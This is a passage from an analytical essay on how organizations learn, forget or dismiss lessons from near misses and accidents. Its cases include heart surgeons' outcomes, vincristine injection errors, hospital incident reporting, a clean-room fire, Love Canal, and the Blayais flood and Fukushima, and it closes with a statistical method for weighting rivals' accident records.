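where n is the number of dangerous situations and q is the chance that each one ends in an accident. Suppose a plant manager thinks that q is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 and considers both equally likely, which makes the average chance about 5 percent. One near miss lowers it only to 4.8 percent. Twenty near misses without an accident lower it to 1.2 percent, so the manager is right to think each situation less dangerous than before. But if the manager had expected one such situation a year and all twenty happened in a year, the expected number of accidents has gone up, from 0.05 a year to 0.24. Near misses can therefore be reassuring about q and alarming about A at the same time. People who notice only that nothing happened will miss this.

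The experiments also suggest that people do not reason in the way Sandman describes, which would lead them to think failure less probable after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

Sandman's warning about hindsight is harder to answer. After an accident, investigators search for earlier near misses and almost always find some. Nobody makes a similar list for plants that had near misses and no accident, so it is hard to tell whether the near misses were a sign of danger.

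People may also choose differently in an experiment than they would in real danger. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina, where people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions about whether to leave.

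For organizations, the best evidence comes from airlines. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This fits the experiments, and it may also help explain why banks learned so much from other banks' near-failures, since a bank close to collapse is plainly in danger. The unalarming near misses may also have been less dangerous and had less to teach. Even so, airlines would benefit from knowing which of them were just as dangerous as the alarming ones, and confidential reporting systems exist partly to find out.

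### Forgetting

Even a well-learned lesson may not last. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in 1993 that accidents recur because organizations have no memory. The people who remember an accident eventually leave. If 15 percent of a plant's staff leave each year, half of those who were there for an accident will be gone in a little over four years. Their successors inherit a rule adopted after the accident, which slows them down, and they may not know why it exists. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) takes up Kletz's point and argues that a system for recording and studying incidents can serve as the organization's memory.

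Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, think that staff turnover is only part of the problem. Starting from NASA's loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, they developed a theory that organizations swing between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. After a serious error, managers focus more on safety. As years pass without another, they turn back to the other goals, and the next serious error becomes more likely.

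They tested the theory on companies that introduced new drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new one approved, or having to add a prominent warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests, and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. The shift toward safety then weakened. Polidoro says that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at both goals.

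The increase in testing may not be a sign of learning. A company whose drug fails to win approval will often have to run more trials if it still wants to sell it, whatever its managers think about safety. The extra trials would then stop when the drug was approved or abandoned, which would look like forgetting. Fewer patents could likewise reflect the money lost on a failed product. Eight years is also a short time to observe a full cycle, given that NASA's two accidents were 17 years apart. The drug companies changed their priorities after an error and then drifted back, but it is less clear that they learned something and forgot it.

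Besides turnover, UT Austin News attributes forgetting to reorganization, pressure from investors, new executives, and complacency after a long period without serious errors. In a computer simulation of how safety produces complacency, Liu and Triantis found that firms that strongly emphasized safety had fewer errors and so accumulated less knowledge from failure. Their model contains no new data, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

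Estimates suggest that lessons fade within a few years. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted the airline data better when it counted the past three years, with weights falling in equal steps for older years, than when it counted only the previous year or went back to 1983, though the main results changed little. In the coal mines, the effect of a mine's own fatal accident lasted about five years.

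House prices follow a similar pattern. In a Georgia county that flooded in 1994, houses on the floodplain sold at a discount that disappeared within four to six years, according to a study cited by Bakkensen, Ding and Ma. In a North Carolina county hit by Hurricanes Fran and Floyd, the discount disappeared after five or six years. Home buyers are not organizations, and the similar figures may be a coincidence. But the flood risk presumably remained in both places, so buyers seem to have stopped thinking about it.

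If a lesson lasts three to five years, an organization needs a new one about that often. Whether its own operations provide one depends largely on its size. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, the twelve largest American airlines averaged about three events each per year. The 174 medium-sized regional airlines averaged about two each over the entire fifteen years, although many of them did not exist for all of it. At most of these regional airlines, the lesson of one event would have faded long before the next. They have the most to gain from other airlines' accidents, but airlines with uniform fleets, which are usually small, showed no improvement as the industry's experience grew.

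## Learning across surgeons and across hospitals

Like a small airline, a single surgeon has few failures to learn from. Hospital records show who operated and where, so researchers can compare what individuals learn with what organizations learn. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, used such records to study how heart surgeons' results changed after their own patients died and after their colleagues' patients died. A colleague's failure is part of the hospital's own experience, so learning from it is not vicarious learning by the organization, which would require a failure at another hospital.

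### Heart surgeons

In a conventional bypass operation, the surgeon stops the heart, grafts on a vessel to carry blood around a blockage, and restarts the heart. In the late 1990s surgeons began to operate on the beating heart, which avoids the harm of stopping it but demands more dexterity. KC and colleagues followed 71 surgeons through 6,516 of these newer operations in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. About 3 percent of the operations failed, or roughly three per surgeon in ten years.

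The equation resembles a learning curve, but it predicts the odds of a death:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S + β₂F + β₃S′ + β₄F′ + controls

Here p is the chance that the patient dies, S and F are the surgeon's own past successes and failures, and S′ and F′ are those of the other surgeons at the same hospital. The controls cover the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the month. The estimates work out as follows:

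| One more earlier operation | Odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| Own success | 0.7 percent lower |
| Own failure | 19 percent higher |
| Colleague's success | no clear change |
| Colleague's failure | 3.5 percent lower |

The surgeons did better after their own successes and their colleagues' failures, and worse after their own failures. They still improved with practice, because their successes far outnumbered their failures. At a death rate of 3 percent, a surgeon has about 32 successes for each failure, and together these lower the odds of another death by about 6 percent.

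KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which concerns how people assign causes. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. A surgeon who attributes a death to bad luck has no reason to change anything, while a colleague who attributes the same death to technique may take more care. The records don't show what any surgeon thought, or even which deaths surgeons knew about, so this explanation remains a guess.

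Harder cases could also explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures. A surgeon who begins to accept sicker patients will have more deaths, and the next patient will also be more likely to die. KC and colleagues found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, but records leave out much of what a surgeon sees at the bedside. Many of the deaths also had little to do with the surgeon, who may have had nothing to learn from them.

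The equation uses the kind of running totals that Bennett and Snyder found misleading. But in their random data, past failures appeared to help and past successes to hurt, the reverse of what KC and colleagues found for surgeons' own operations. The running totals are therefore unlikely to have produced that result. They are a greater concern for the effect of colleagues' failures, which is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

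If the pattern is real, it may help explain why individuals and organizations seem to learn differently. Madsen and Desai found that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes. KC and colleagues suggest that an organization can improve after a failure even if the person who failed does not, because others in the organization learn from watching. They speculate that a firm may learn more if it replaces the manager responsible, since those who observed the failure stay, but they had no data on who kept their jobs in any of these studies.

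Failures at other hospitals had no significant effect on a surgeon's results, but this is weak evidence against vicarious learning because the test could hardly have detected any. The main equation gives each month its own level of risk. If the test of other hospitals' failures did the same, it removed most of the evidence for vicarious learning, just as separate yearly levels do in studies of accidents.

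### Whether the surgeon data are sound

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after accusations of data fabrication in at least four other papers. Journals have retracted the four, and Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard without deciding whether there had been misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

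According to Data Colada, a research blog written by professors, Harvard's investigation found direct evidence of data tampering. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) compares two versions of the data behind a fifth paper, a 2011 experiment in which teams folded T-shirts. The counts differed for 29 of the 159 participants who appeared in both files, and the blog presents this as evidence of fraud.

The surgeon study is not one of these five papers. Its data describe operations in hospitals, whereas the T-shirt data came from an experiment the researchers ran themselves. Both of Gino's co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in Gino's joint papers, that Gino had no part in collecting the data for this one. The website posts such answers without checking them, and these answers do not show who handled the data later. They are reassuring, but a new analysis of the original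 hospital records would be much better evidence.

### Experiments on failure

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, tested the same idea in five experiments with 1,674 people. In one, more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service, such as whether poor service costs American companies about $90 billion or about $60 billion a year. Every question had two possible answers, so anyone who heard that a guess was wrong could work out the right one. One group received feedback on the first four questions they had answered correctly and the other on the first four they had answered wrongly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do We Really Learn From Our Mistakes?*

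Chicago Booth, Fishbach's business school, reports that on a later test, the telemarketers who had heard about their successes got 62 percent right, and those who had heard about their failures got 48 percent. Guessing would have earned about 50 percent. In another version, people guessed which of two unfamiliar symbols stood for an animal, and later had to choose the one that stood for a non-living object. They scored 80 percent after success and 59 percent after failure.

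Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem. In their review *You Think Failure is Hard?*, they report that people told they were wrong later remembered fewer of their own answers than people given no feedback. They also report that participants who played learned less from their own failures than from their own successes, but participants who watched another person play learned as much from that person's failures as from that person's successes.

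Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, reproduced the basic effect under the original conditions in two experiments with 520 people. They also varied how they described the pay. They told some participants that they would earn 50 cents for each correct answer on the test, and others that they had $2.00 and would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer, which came to the same amount. Among those who stood to lose money, the gap between learning from success and learning from failure was no longer significant. The gap also lost significance when participants saw the correct answer spelled out, although the evidence that this made a difference was weaker. *Learning from failure* (2024), a set of six experiments with 1,306 people, reproduced the original effect in three studies that varied the wording of the feedback.

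The effect is repeatable, but *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* proposes a different cause for it. Suppose someone guesses that symbol A is the animal and then ignores the feedback. On the test, that person will probably choose symbol B as the non-living object, to be consistent. This answer is right only if the original guess was right, so a person who learned nothing does well after success and badly after failure.

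A simple model shows how much this could explain. Let L be the share of answers that people learn, equal after success and failure, and let k be the chance that they answer consistently when they have learned nothing. The scores are then:

after success: L + (1 − L)k

after failure: L + (1 − L)(1 − k)

If L is 0.39 and k is 0.67, the scores are 80 and 59 percent, the same as in the symbol experiment. People in that experiment could therefore have learned equally well from success and failure. The commentary also describes an experiment that produced the same gap without giving anyone feedback.

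A published reply argues that people have no reason to stand by a first guess once they have better information. The memory results also support the original self-esteem explanation, since a habit of answering consistently would not make people forget their answers. But the consistency explanation fits the observers' results just as well. Observers have made no guess to be consistent with, so the gap should disappear for them whether or not self-esteem plays a role.

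The experiments therefore suggest that people can learn from another person's failure when they see it and know what the right answer was. They may learn less from their own failures, but this is less certain and may depend on what they stand to lose. Such clear lessons are rare in hospitals, where a death can have several causes and staff elsewhere may never hear about it.

### Vincristine

Doctors inject vincristine, a drug for leukaemia and lymphoma, into a vein. Many of the same patients also need other drugs injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Vincristine injected there by mistake destroys nerve tissue and nearly always kills the patient. The medical literature has described the error since 1968, and by 2007 the World Health Organization had counted 55 cases.

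British health officials knew about the danger before the best-known British case. In June 2000 a government expert group published *An Organisation with a Memory*, a report on why the National Health Service kept repeating its mistakes. It found that wrongly given spinal injections had killed or paralysed at least 13 patients since 1985, and it set a target of eliminating such cases by the end of 2001. Thirteen cases in about 15 years is fewer than one a year nationwide, so almost every hospital had to learn about the danger from another hospital's patient.

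On 4 January 2001, a doctor at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of an 18-year-old with leukaemia, who died four weeks later. Brian Toft, who led the external inquiry, traced the death to a series of weaknesses in how the hospital worked. The hospital meant to give the spinal drug and the vincristine on different days, but both syringes reached the ward together. The supervising doctor was new to the post and believed the second syringe held a different drug that is injected into the spine. The junior doctor questioned the drug but went ahead after the supervisor confirmed it. The syringe fitted the spinal needle, so the equipment did not prevent the injection.

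New national rules followed in 2001, limiting spinal chemotherapy to trained and registered staff and requiring hospitals to keep it apart from drugs meant for the veins. These were sensible precautions, but the Nottingham hospital already had a rule about separating the drugs. Junior doctors move between hospitals every few months, so each new group has to learn and follow such rules for them to keep working.

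Putting vincristine in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe gives much better protection. The pharmacy dilutes the drug in around 50 millilitres of liquid, which drips into a vein through a tube. The bag looks nothing like a syringe for a spinal injection, and it contains far more liquid than a doctor would inject into the spine. The World Health Organization recommended bags in 2007, and England's patient safety agency told hospitals in 2008 to use them for adults and teenagers. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has reported that it knows of no case in which someone gave vincristine into the spine from a bag. The error is so rare that a lack of known cases would be weak evidence by itself, but the bag also makes the mistake physically awkward.

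Some hospitals had a medical reason to keep using syringes. Vincristine damages tissue if it leaks out of a vein, and a nurse who injects it by hand can watch for a leak and stop at once. Preparing a bag also takes more work. In the United States, an alliance of cancer centres was still campaigning for bags in 2016.

Bags make the error unlikely, and a different connector can block it altogether, because an ordinary syringe will not fit a spinal needle that has its own type of fitting. An international standard for such fittings appeared in 2016. In January 2024, 23 years after the Nottingham death, England's health service gave hospitals a year to switch to them. For most of that time, people had understood the error and agreed that it mattered. Changing the equipment took longer, and no hospital could do it alone.

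### Why reports change so little

Few errors become as well known as the vincristine deaths. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that people keep failures private partly because they don't realise the information is useful to others. Incident-reporting systems are meant to overcome this. *An Organisation with a Memory* called for a national system, drawing on aviation's confidential reporting. England's began in 2003 and eventually received more than two million reports a year.

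Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of incident-reporting systems in a 2015 *Milbank Quarterly* paper. They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change procedures or working conditions, but little evidence that patients were harmed less or that hospital culture changed.

Part of the difficulty is the volume of reports. Reading two million reports at five minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about a hundred people, before anyone investigated anything. Most reports describe events that caused no harm, and rare but deadly errors are easy to miss among them. A computer can sort the reports, but a brief account from a busy nurse often leaves out why the event happened.

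The reports are also a poor sample. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In 2025 the same office counted harm recorded in any of the hospitals' monitoring systems and found that they had still missed about half. Staff often did not regard the event as harm or did not think they should record it. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and fewer still led to improvements.

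Because so much goes unreported, a hospital with many reports may just be more open than other hospitals. Managers who treat a high count as a failing give staff a reason to report less. Staff also have little reason to file another report if they never hear what happened to the last one.

Even a good report may reach someone who cannot fix the problem. A ward manager who learns about a confusing syringe can put up a notice or retrain the nurses, but only manufacturers and national bodies can change the syringe, so local staff tend to choose remedies that depend on people's memory. The vincristine error was already well documented before England had a national reporting system, and millions more reports would have added little to what doctors knew.

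In 2024, England finished replacing its national reporting system with one meant to make reports easier to file and analyse. The new system may help people find patterns, but it does not give anyone more power to act on them. Penny Dash's 2025 review for the government found that England had put considerable resources into patient safety over the previous decade but had seen relatively small improvements.

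## Why firms judge rivals' accidents irrelevant

An organization can understand another's accident fairly well and still decide that nothing like it could happen in its own operations. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods base their account of such dismissals on a fire at a factory whose safety staff already knew about a very similar fire elsewhere.

### The clean-room fire

A fire broke out during maintenance on a machine in the clean room of a large American high-technology plant. Automatic systems shut off the flow of chemicals and put out the fire. No one was injured, but the fire may have cost the company more than a million dollars.

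The company had an excellent safety record. Most jobs on the machine required two workers, so one could watch the other. Company policy required an investigation within days of any incident and a written notice of the findings to every other plant.

Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010), in *Behind Human Error*, describe a fire at an American plant. Investigators found in the company's files that one of its plants abroad had had a very similar fire earlier that year. The official notice of that fire had been slow and incomplete, but the relevant people at the American plant had heard about it informally as soon as it happened. The plant's safety staff had reviewed it and noted that it happened in another country, on a slightly different model of the machine, at a plant with different fire containment systems. They decided that it couldn't happen at their own plant and did not look for similar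 hazards there. The workers also knew about the foreign fire, and took it as a sign that their colleagues abroad were less skilled and less careful.

The earlier fire seemed important to people at the company only after they had a fire of their own. The company then brought in Cook and Woods, who used the later fire to study how people worked around the machine. They found that the two-person rule often could not work, because in some procedures one worker had to read the steps from a screen while the other carried them out, and in others the two stood on opposite sides of the machine.

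The company's investigators had noticed that the chemical lines were labeled outside the machine but not inside it. The broader review prompted an engineer to suggest checking the labels everywhere the plant used the chemical. A manager pointed out that the plant's strict rules for handling the chemical stopped where the pipes entered the machine, and argued for extending them. These hazards existed before the American fire, so a review after the earlier foreign fire could have found them.

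Some people at the plant still saw little to learn. Workers on another shift blamed the fire on the lower skills of the shift on duty, although one of the workers involved was among the better skilled. Managers and workers in other parts of the plant reacted similarly. The company's recommendations included sending accident reports to other plants faster, which would have made no difference here because the plant already knew about the foreign fire.

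### Four premises

The argument behind distancing through differencing has four premises:

1. Any two sites differ in some way.
2. People who review an accident elsewhere look for differences before they look for similarities.
3. They accept a difference as a reason to dismiss the accident without asking whether it would have prevented it.
4. They therefore drop the lesson.

Any two sites have both differences and similarities. Woods and colleagues accept that every event is unique at one level of analysis and part of a pattern at another. A long list of either differences or similarities therefore doesn't show whether an accident at one site is relevant to the other.

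There is much less evidence that reviewers look for differences first. The safety staff found differences, but nobody recorded what they had looked for, so they may have compared the two plants fairly and reached the wrong answer. The company's accident reports also focused on what was unique about each event, which made differences easier to find than similarities. If the reports were the problem, the company could write them differently, which is easier than changing how people think.

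The case better supports the claim that reviewers accepted differences without testing them. Being in a different country doesn't prevent a fire. A different model of the machine might have mattered if the manufacturer had changed the part that caused the first fire, but Woods and colleagues don't mention anyone checking this. Different containment systems gave the safety staff a fair reason to expect that any fire would be small, but not that there would be none, because such systems can limit the damage but cannot stop a fire from starting. The American plant's systems worked as intended, and the fire was still expensive.

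When a firm dismisses the lesson of a rival's accident by citing differences between their sites, those differences may not be the real reason. A manager who has already decided that a remedy costs too much may cite them afterwards to justify the decision. The written review would look the same in both cases, but a more careful comparison of the two sites would help only if the reviewers had made an honest mistake.

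### Motives for dismissal

*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, treats neglect of other organizations' experience as a symptom. It separately lists conditions that can cause such symptoms, including denial, complacency and fear of liability. A firm may dismiss a rival's accident for one or more of these reasons.

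The reaction of the other shift is the clearest evidence that people dismiss accidents by blaming the operator. These workers shared an area of the plant with the shift that had the fire, so they could not dismiss the fire because it happened in another country or on another model of machine, and they blamed the people instead. Woods and colleagues argue that once reviewers attribute an accident to human error, the remedy seems to be local discipline or retraining, and no other site has a reason to change.

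Blaming others does not always prevent learning, though. KC and colleagues suggested that when heart surgeons improved after a colleague's patient died, it was because they blamed the colleague's technique and took more care themselves. The workers at the plant also blamed their colleagues, but did nothing. Perhaps people can imagine making the same error in technique as a colleague but not being as careless, though neither study tested this.

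An accident elsewhere can also threaten an organization's opinion of itself. Woods and colleagues use Zvi Lanir's distinction between ordinary surprises, which require an organization only to learn one more fact about the world, and fundamental surprises, which require it to admit that it was wrong about itself.

Woods and colleagues use the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The American nuclear industry had planned for large equipment failures, but this accident came from several small failures combined with operators' misreadings of the situation. Woods and colleagues think the industry first recognized this problem, then went back to treating the accident as a set of technical faults. They also say the changes after the accident clearly improved some aspects of safety, so this was at most a partial failure to learn. An industry may prefer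 technical fixes because they are easier to carry out, regardless of how it sees itself.

Managers who fear legal liability have a reason to dismiss an accident even if they privately think it relevant. A written statement that their plant shares another plant's weakness could help someone suing the company or opposing its licence. Because this fear also discourages people from writing things down, researchers rarely find direct evidence of it. One exception is the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, discussed below, which later admitted to this fear.

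There is less evidence about competition. A firm has a commercial reason to tell customers that it differs from a competitor that has had an accident. Anthropic had that reason when it compared its own security incidents in 2026 with OpenAI's, although a firm with that motive can still be right about the differences. People also dismiss accidents when no competitor is involved. Both fires in Cook and Woods's case happened at plants of the same company, which would have gained nothing from a repeat.

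### What the chemical industry noticed

People may also ignore an accident simply because it never gets their attention. Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, studied this in the American chemical industry. They chose eight environmental events in four pairs and counted the articles about each in the trade magazine *Chemical Week* and in two national newspapers. The counts for the year after each event were:

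| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on resources, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Cuyahoga River fire, Ohio, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal chemical dump, New York, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, Texas, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |
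| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 | 5 |
| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 | 2 |

Neither the size of an event nor its coverage in the national press explains these numbers. The two oil spills each released about 10.7 million gallons, but *Chemical Week* covered only one of them. The *Exxon Valdez* received far more national press coverage than Love Canal but far less attention from the chemical industry.

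Hoffman and Ocasio conclude that the chemical industry paid attention to an event when outsiders held the industry responsible or when its own members thought its image was at stake. The river fire in Cleveland burned oily industrial waste, but the city's newspaper treated the fire as an embarrassment to the city and blamed no company. At Love Canal, the Hooker company was known to have buried 21,800 tons of chemical waste. The *Exxon Valdez* spill interested *Chemical Week* mainly because an Exxon subsidiary made chemicals for breaking up the oil, and their success or failure would reflect on the industry.

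If this is right, firms may overlook an accident they could learn a lot from because nobody is blaming them for it. But Hoffman and Ocasio developed their explanation by going back and forth between the theory and the same eight events, so those events cannot also be used to test it. Two of the events were books, two were days of demonstrations, and only Love Canal was clearly caused by a chemical company.

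Love Canal also shows that attention to an accident does not guarantee learning. *Chemical Week* published ten articles on it in a year. In an early one, the magazine argued that the same thing was unlikely to happen elsewhere in the country, but admitted that there was no way to tell. In the same article, it defended Hooker's method of burying waste as standard practice in the 1940s and 1950s. If so, other companies had probably buried waste the same way. A 1980 federal law later made companies responsible for cleaning up thousands of other abandoned sites.

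This looks like distancing through differencing by an industry that was paying close attention. It could also reflect a fear of liability, because a company that compared its old dumps with Love Canal might have had to pay for them. The magazine published an editorial insisting that Hooker had no legal liability. The articles cannot show which motive mattered more. Companies may also have quietly inspected their dumps while the magazine defended them in public.

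### Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary in France when high winds and a high tide drove waves over the plant's defences. The water was only about 30 centimetres deep in the worst corner of the site, according to the IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience*, but it ran through underground passages into the lower levels of the buildings. At two of the four reactors, it disabled the emergency systems for injecting water into the reactor and spraying the building around it. The plant's designers had not considered that high waves and high water might occur together.

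On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded the site less than an hour later. The water disabled most of the emergency generators and batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

The 1999 flood at Blayais and the accident at Fukushima Daiichi were less alike than some later accounts suggest. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, describes Blayais in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) as a flood that caused a loss of power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014), however, attributes the loss of outside power to the storm. Emergency power was available at Blayais throughout, and the reactors never lost cooling. Blayais showed that water getting past a plant's defences can disable important safety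 systems at several reactors at once, but it did not show that a flood would cause a meltdown.

After the Blayais nuclear plant in France flooded in 1999, French engineers reassessed the flood protection of every nuclear plant in the country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, European countries significantly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events after the flood, and Japanese operators knew about it.

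TEPCO confirms that it received and evaluated the information. Its reviewers looked at why the French defences had failed and concluded that Japanese plants were different because their designs already allowed for the worst conceivable tsunamis and high tides. Unlike the differences in the clean-room case, this one would have prevented a flood if it had been true. The reviewers asked whether the same cause could arise in Japan but failed to ask what would happen if water got in for some other reason.

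They were also too confident about the worst conceivable tsunami. When Blayais flooded, the design of Fukushima Daiichi assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of one that had arrived from Chile in 1960. TEPCO later acknowledged that research on tsunamis along that coast covered only about 400 years. If a huge tsunami strikes on average once every T years, the chance of finding none in 400 years is about:

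P = e^(−400/T)

A tsunami that comes once in 1,000 years has a 67 percent chance of being absent from the record. Its absence was therefore weak evidence that such a tsunami could not happen, especially since nuclear designers generally ignored only events rarer than once in a million years.

TEPCO responded similarly to other warnings from abroad. In 2001 the Maanshan nuclear plant in Taiwan lost outside power and its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO concluded that a similar event was very unlikely at its own plants because it inspected and maintained them properly. Japanese regulators accepted this answer. In 2004 a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear plant at Madras in India. TEPCO did not formally evaluate this event because it had the lowest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, but it did review whether its own pumps and motors were watertight.

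Cost also played a part. TEPCO raised its assumed tsunami height to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002 and moved some pumps higher. In 2008 it provisionally calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company estimated that an embankment against such a wave would cost tens of billions of yen, doubted the calculation, and the following year asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the question. TEPCO reported the result of its calculation to the regulator four days before the accident.

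TEPCO also neglected cheaper measures, and cost does not explain why. The company says that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power might have reduced the damage. In 2006 a trainee at its headquarters worked out how a higher-than-expected tsunami would affect one of the Fukushima reactors and proposed countermeasures. TEPCO now considers some of these proposals useful, but nobody took them seriously at the time. The planners who wrote the plant's emergency procedures assumed that a complete loss of mains and generator power would last no more than 30 minutes, according to INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety body. They relied on the plant's many power lines and backup generators, but the earthquake cut off the lines and the tsunami disabled most of the generators.

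TEPCO explains that its managers feared the plant might lose its permit or face a long shutdown if they acknowledged that a flood could exceed its design. They also worried about a lawsuit seeking to revoke the permit, and expected local communities and regulators to demand excessive measures. Extra safety work also meant a heavier workload for the departments that reviewed foreign accidents. These fears would have discouraged a cheap measure almost as much as an expensive one, because either would have implied that the plant was not already safe.

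TEPCO knew of the lesson from Blayais but dismissed it, partly because it was mistaken about its own defences and partly because of the possible consequences of accepting it. It missed another lesson altogether. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. TEPCO's staff visited American plants but did not notice these preparations, and they missed references to them in published reports. During the accident, workers at Fukushima improvised very similar measures, such as pumping in water from fire engines and connecting temporary batteries.

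TEPCO wrote this account after critics had called its previous report self-justifying, and the task force that wrote it was instructed to look for organizational causes. Because its members knew the outcome, they may have given past reviewers clearer motives than those reviewers had. But the company had little to gain by admitting that it had put off safety measures to protect its permit, which makes that part of the account more believable.

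### Dismissals that no accident followed

Researchers know about the reviews at the American plant and at TEPCO because accidents followed. If a plant dismisses a fire abroad as irrelevant and never has one itself, nobody is likely to investigate the decision. Sandman likewise complained that investigators look for near misses only after something has gone wrong.

Suppose 100 plants hear about a fire, 80 of them dismiss it as irrelevant, and four of the 100 later have similar fires. If dismissal doesn't affect the risk, about three of the four fires will be at plants that dismissed the warning. A researcher who studies only those four fires will find dismissal in most cases and may conclude that it caused them. To test this, the researcher would have to compare the rate of fires at the 80 plants that dismissed the warning with the rate at the 20 that did not.

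Some of the evidence comes from before anyone knew the outcome. Within weeks of the emergency at Love Canal, *Chemical Week* called another Love Canal unlikely. Cook and Woods heard workers on the other shift, who had not had a fire themselves, dismiss the fire. These observations make it more likely that dismissal is common, but they do not show how much it adds to the risk.

The large statistical studies, which include organizations that never had another accident, suggest that dismissing other firms' accidents is far from universal. Coal mines became somewhat safer after deaths at other mines. Railroads also learned from each other's accidents, but they learned least when their own results were close to what they expected, which is when managers have the least reason to think that someone else's accident concerns them. But these studies don't record what managers thought about accidents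 elsewhere, so a firm that dismissed an accident would look the same as one that never heard about it or couldn't afford to respond.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give safety engineers a report of a fire at another plant, varying only a detail that could not have affected the fire, such as the country, and ask which checks they would make at their own plants. If engineers proposed fewer checks for a foreign fire than for a domestic one, neither cost nor ignorance of the fire could explain the difference.

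## When a rival's accident really is less relevant

Firms are sometimes right to dismiss another firm's accident. After a Concorde's tyre burst at Heathrow in 1993, only airlines that flew Concordes needed to consider strengthening the aircraft's deflector. The Air France accident in 2000 was relevant to other airlines too, because the strip of metal that cut the Concorde's tyre could have cut the tyre of any aircraft on that runway.

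Firms also can't act on everything they hear. If a plant receives 200 accident reports a year and an engineer spends a week on each, it needs four or five full-time engineers, who will have no time for hazards the plant already knows about. A firm therefore needs a way to give an outside accident some weight, but less than one of its own. Statisticians who analyse drug trials have a similar problem with the results of earlier trials, and their solution also works for accidents.

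### Counting part of a rival's record

Suppose a firm wants to estimate its accident rate per run, where a run is, for example, one flight or one batch of chemicals. It describes its starting belief with a gamma distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate, with shape 1 and rate 1,000. This belief has a mean of one accident per 1,000 runs and carries as much weight as a record of one accident in 1,000 runs. If the firm then completes 1,000 runs without an accident, its estimate falls to one accident in 2,000 runs, or 0.0005 per run.

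Suppose a firm has had one accident in 2,000 runs and a rival has had two in 1,000. If the two firms ran exactly the same risk, the firm should add the rival's record in full, which gives three accidents in 3,000 runs, or 0.001 per run. If they had nothing in common, it should leave the rival's record out.

The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, covers the cases in between. It raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power w between 0 and 1. If r is the accident rate, the likelihood of the rival's record is proportional to:

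r² e^(−1,000r)

Raised to the power w, this becomes:

r^(2w) e^(−1,000wr)

That is the likelihood of 2w accidents in 1,000w runs, so at w = 0.5 the rival's record counts as one accident in 500 runs. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the weight in the same way, as the share of the outside patients that a trial adds to its own. The firm's estimate is then:

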